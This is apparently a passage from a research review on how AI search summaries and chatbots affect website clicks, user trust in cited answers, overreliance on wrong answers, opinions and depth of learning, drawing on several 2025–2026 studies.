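Google has said the clicks it still sends to websites are higher quality. Agarwal and Sen found no sign of this. People who clicked stayed on the site about as long in both groups and were equally likely to leave immediately.

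Removing the overviews did not make people less satisfied with Google either. After two weeks, both groups gave it an average of 4.0 or 4.1 out of 5 for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding things. This is surprising if overviews save as much effort as Google suggests. But a general rating can miss small benefits, and people may not remember saving ten seconds on some searches. The April version of the paper does not report how long searches took, which would test convenience more directly.

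People in the AI Mode group clicked even less, 0.36 times per conversation compared with 0.52 times per search for normal Google, and gave ratings between 2.9 and 3.2. Many dropped out or installed other extensions to avoid it. The comparison is only suggestive, because those who stayed probably minded it least, and few people would choose a chatbot for every search, even when they just want a particular website.

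### Do chatbot users visit fewer websites?

*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found that people visited more different websites each week after they began using a chatbot regularly. If AI answers were replacing reading, they should have visited fewer. The study used browsing records from the data company Comscore to follow 4,394 people who became regular users between August 2023 and January 2024. The increase faded only gradually over the next three months. Their use of search engines also rose for a short time.

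The researchers caution that chatbot use may not be the cause. Someone who is planning a move abroad or writing a thesis may start using a chatbot and visit many new websites for that same reason. Comparing them with other users in the same week cannot rule out this explanation, because people do not start using chatbots at random.

A second set of data covers 308 people who had installed tracking software since May 2025. Chatbot users used a chatbot in only about 8% of their browsing sessions. They visited an average of 20.8 websites in sessions with both a search engine and a chatbot, 17.1 with a search engine alone, and about six with a chatbot alone. Much of the difference reflects how long the sessions were. After adjusting for length and for differences between people, sessions with both tools still included about two more sites than search-only sessions, while chatbot-only sessions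 were no different from search-only ones.

People who use both the chatbot and search could be checking the chatbot's answers. Of the sessions with a single switch between the two, 60% went from search to the chatbot and 40% from the chatbot to search. Someone checking a chatbot's claim on Google would normally go from the chatbot to search, but so would someone who had moved on to something else.

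One of the paper's results seems to contradict the randomised experiment. People visited more websites in sessions where an AI Overview appeared, 17.2 against 12.1 when they used only search engines. Gholami and colleagues suggest that overviews save time that people then spend on other sites. They also point out that Google shows overviews for the kind of question that leads to a lot of reading. A simpler explanation is that a session counted as having an overview if one appeared at any point, so the more searches people made, the more likely they were to see one and the more sites they would visit. The researchers adjusted for session length but not for the number of searches, so the experiment is a much better guide to what an overview does.

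Research findings differ on whether chatbots reduce web searches. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes research in which people who adopted chatbots made fewer web searches. The Comscore records in *Beyond Search* end in 2024, before chatbots with built-in web search were common. People whose chatbots can read websites for them have less reason to visit any.

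### References raise trust even when they are faulty

People who rarely open sources may still take their presence as a good sign. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this on 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults. Each person saw answers to nine questions, such as whether more gun control would increase or reduce crime and how often adults need vaccines. The text came from Google's AI Overviews and was presented to some people as an AI answer and to others as a traditional search result, so the information was identical. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was, and said whether they would share it with a friend.

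On average, people trusted the text less when they thought AI had produced it. This result is less certain than the others because it was the only one that did not fully hold up when the researchers re-tested them all with a stricter statistical method. College graduates, people who had worked in technology and frequent users of AI trusted the AI answers more than others did.

The researchers then added features to the AI answer, each for a different group:

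| Feature | Trust | Clicks | Time spent on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference links | Higher | More | More |
| Colours marking uncertain text | Lower | Fewer | Less |
| Google's explanation of how AI search works | No change on average | Fewer | No change |

Links raised trust by the same amount whether they were valid or faulty, meaning broken or invented. A dead link looks the same as a working one until someone clicks it, so this is the result one would expect if most people never clicked. An engine therefore gains no extra trust from users by making sure its links are real.

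Links raised trust more among people without a college degree and people outside the technology industry, who may be less able to spot a bad answer in other ways. Links significantly raised trust in answers about inflation, police oversight and whether AI will replace jobs, but not in answers about the other six topics, including vaccines and gun control.

The answers did not change in the experiment, so it does not show that faulty links make people believe false statements. An answer with a broken link could still be true. But real engines also produce false answers with citations, and nothing in these results suggests that readers would treat these answers differently.

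People who trusted the AI answers more also clicked more and spent less time on the answers. Li and Aral read this as a sign of less critical thinking. Alternatively, people who already knew about a subject may have recognised a sound answer and needed less time. The survey dates from 2024, but the model's age matters less than in most studies because the researchers were testing how the answers were presented.

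### Speed, and errors that people accept

Spatharioti and colleagues compared ordinary search with a tool based on a language model in two randomised experiments, published in 2025 as *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. According to *The Rise of AI Search*, people with the AI tool took half as long and made fewer queries. They were about as accurate as people with ordinary search when the model was correct, but they relied on it too much when it made a mistake.

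Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. Let e be the share of questions it gets wrong, R the share of people who reach the right conclusion when the model is right, and W the share who do so when it is wrong. Then:

overall accuracy = R × (1 − e) + W × e

Suppose 90% of people get the right answer with ordinary search, while with an AI tool 95% get it when the tool is right and 30% when it is wrong. These numbers are invented, but they show how the tool's error rate can determine whether it helps. At an error rate of 1%, people using the tool would be right 94% of the time, more often than with ordinary search. At 9%, the rate that Oumi found for AI Overviews on obscure facts, they would be right 89% of the time, slightly less often than with ordinary search. The two would be equal at an error rate of about 8%.

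For routine questions, a person may well be better off with the AI tool, and will also finish sooner. As models improve, W matters less to the average result and more to the cases that models still get wrong. Users who have had many good answers have little reason to suspect the next one.

An early version of this research dates from 2023. Today's models make fewer mistakes, but that does not show whether people have become better at noticing them.

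### Marking the doubtful parts

One remedy is to show readers which parts of an answer are uncertain. AI Overviews rarely do this in words. According to *The Rise of AI Search*, Spatharioti and colleagues found that highlighting the model's confidence reduced overreliance without slowing people down.

Li and Aral's results are less encouraging. Some participants saw answers with only the uncertain text marked, in orange, while others also saw high-confidence text marked in green. Both versions lowered trust in the answer as a whole, though orange alone lowered it more. People who saw the colours also clicked less and spent less time reading. A good warning would send readers to the source of a doubtful claim, but these readers seem to have become less interested in the whole answer.

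The two studies measured different things, so both could be right. Spatharioti and colleagues looked at whether people made better decisions when the model was wrong. Li and Aral asked people how much they trusted answers about disputed policies, which often had no single right conclusion. Lower trust is an improvement if the answer is false and a loss if it is true, and Li and Aral's experiment was not set up to distinguish these cases.

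Highlighting also works only if the model's confidence is a reliable guide to its accuracy. Artificial Analysis' tests of how often models guess when they don't know the answer suggest that this reliability varies greatly between models. A false claim marked in green would probably do more damage than an unmarked one.

General explanations did not make people more careful. Li and Aral showed some participants Google's explanation of AI Overviews, which lists pros and cons and states that "high quality web results" reduce invented content. On average it had no effect on trust, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI, the users who most need a warning.

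People's trust in an answer did depend on the displayed percentage of users who had supposedly found it helpful, a number that the researchers chose at random and that had nothing to do with accuracy. People trusted the same kind of answer less when the number was between 5% and 35% than when it was between 65% and 95%. A website that collects such ratings would be measuring what earlier readers liked, and those readers may not have checked the answers either.

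### The "Chat-Chamber" study

An older experiment shows what can happen when people accept false answers. In *The Chat-Chamber Effect*, Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos (2025) asked 50 people in India and 64 in Ireland to research LGBTQIA+ politicians in their countries, for example whether any had won seats in parliament and when. About half used ChatGPT 3.5, the model ChatGPT launched with in 2022, and the others used Google.

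| Country | Correct answers with ChatGPT 3.5 | Correct answers with Google |
|---|---|---|
| India, three questions | 15 of 75 (20%) | 70 of 75 (93%) |
| Ireland, four questions | 10 of 136 (7%) | 61 of 120 (51%) |

ChatGPT sometimes made up politicians, and sometimes described real ones as gay when they had never said they were. Most of its wrong answers to the first Indian question said that no such person had ever been elected to a state assembly, although Shabnam Mausi Bano, who is transgender, held a seat from 1998 to 2003.

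The researchers then interviewed 23 of the participants. Only two of the 11 ChatGPT users had checked its answers, compared with 10 of the 12 Google users. One man had read that a politician was gay and took the politician's long hair and marital problems as support for the claim. Another trusted a name he had never heard because ChatGPT's training covered the date of the election. A Google user envied the ChatGPT group, complaining that "In Google, there is no correct answer, but a bunch of choices".

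That complaint fairly describes why Google users checked more. They had to open several websites to find an answer and could compare them as they went. Checking did not always help, and one of the Irish interviewees who used Google and checked still got all four questions wrong.

Jacob and colleagues coined the term "Chat-Chamber" for a loop in which a chatbot gives people false information that suits their views and they accept it without checking. Their evidence that people accept false answers unchecked is better than their evidence that the answers suit people's views. Several interviewees found false answers believable because they fitted with growing acceptance of gay people. But most interviewees were liberal and would not have hoped to hear that India had never elected an LGBTQIA+ politician, as one answer said. They seem to have believed ChatGPT whether or not it agreed with them.

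The design may also have discouraged checking. The instructions barred ChatGPT users from using any other service during the task and from changing their answers afterwards, although they could check their answers at the end. The interviewees had volunteered, and nearly all were in their twenties.

These error rates don't show how accurate current products are. ChatGPT 3.5 could not search the web, and a modern answer engine would probably find most of these politicians in seconds. The study is more useful as a record of how people reasoned about a confident answer. The researchers expect people to trust better models in the same way, but say this still needs testing.

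### Effects on opinions

An answer can change people's opinions on an issue as well as their factual beliefs. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which about 2,000 participants saw a mock search page. Some saw an AI summary at the top or in the middle of the page, and others saw no summary.

People who saw a summary moved towards its position. Seeing a summary accounted for about 5% of the variation in attitudes to the issue, and just under 2% of the variation in what people intended to do and which policies they supported. These effects are modest, but they came from one short text on a page that also had ordinary results. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes slightly more than one in the middle, a difference that accounted for 0.4% of the variation. Where it appeared made no significant difference to intentions or policy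 support.

Position therefore seems to matter much less for persuasion than for clicks. In Agarwal and Sen's data, overviews lower on the page had no effect on clicks. Both findings can be true if people read a summary in the middle of the page and then still click through to a source.

People search partly to find out what to think, so a change of opinion is not a harm in itself, but it becomes one if the summary is false or leaves out a side. Sharma and colleagues measured too small a change in attitudes to be sure that their slanted chatbots had any effect, but their study was much smaller.

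Agarwal and Sen found that two weeks with or without overviews made no difference to how much people trusted AI-generated information in general. So summaries can influence people's opinions on a subject without changing their view of AI.

### What people learn

In the British trials by Luettgau and colleagues, people learned as much from a chatbot as from a search engine. Melumad and Yun studied how deeply people learn. In *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning* (2025), they found that people learned less deeply from language models' summaries than from web links. Gholami and colleagues cite this study and work by Spatharioti and colleagues as evidence that people find AI tools more convenient or better but risk relying on them too much and learning less.

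A likely reason is that people who follow links have to compare and interpret the pages themselves. Someone who reads three pages about lawn weeds has to decide which advice applies to her garden and work out why one page recommends weedkiller and another does not. With a summary, the model has already done this. Someone who reads only the summary may be able to repeat the same tips but find it harder to explain them or adapt them when the weeds come back.

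This matters a lot to someone who will advise other people, but little to someone who only wants to know when to mow. A reader can get both speed and depth by starting with the summary and then opening the links. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, however, people who saw an overview went no further than Google's own pages or its advertisements in 72% of searches.
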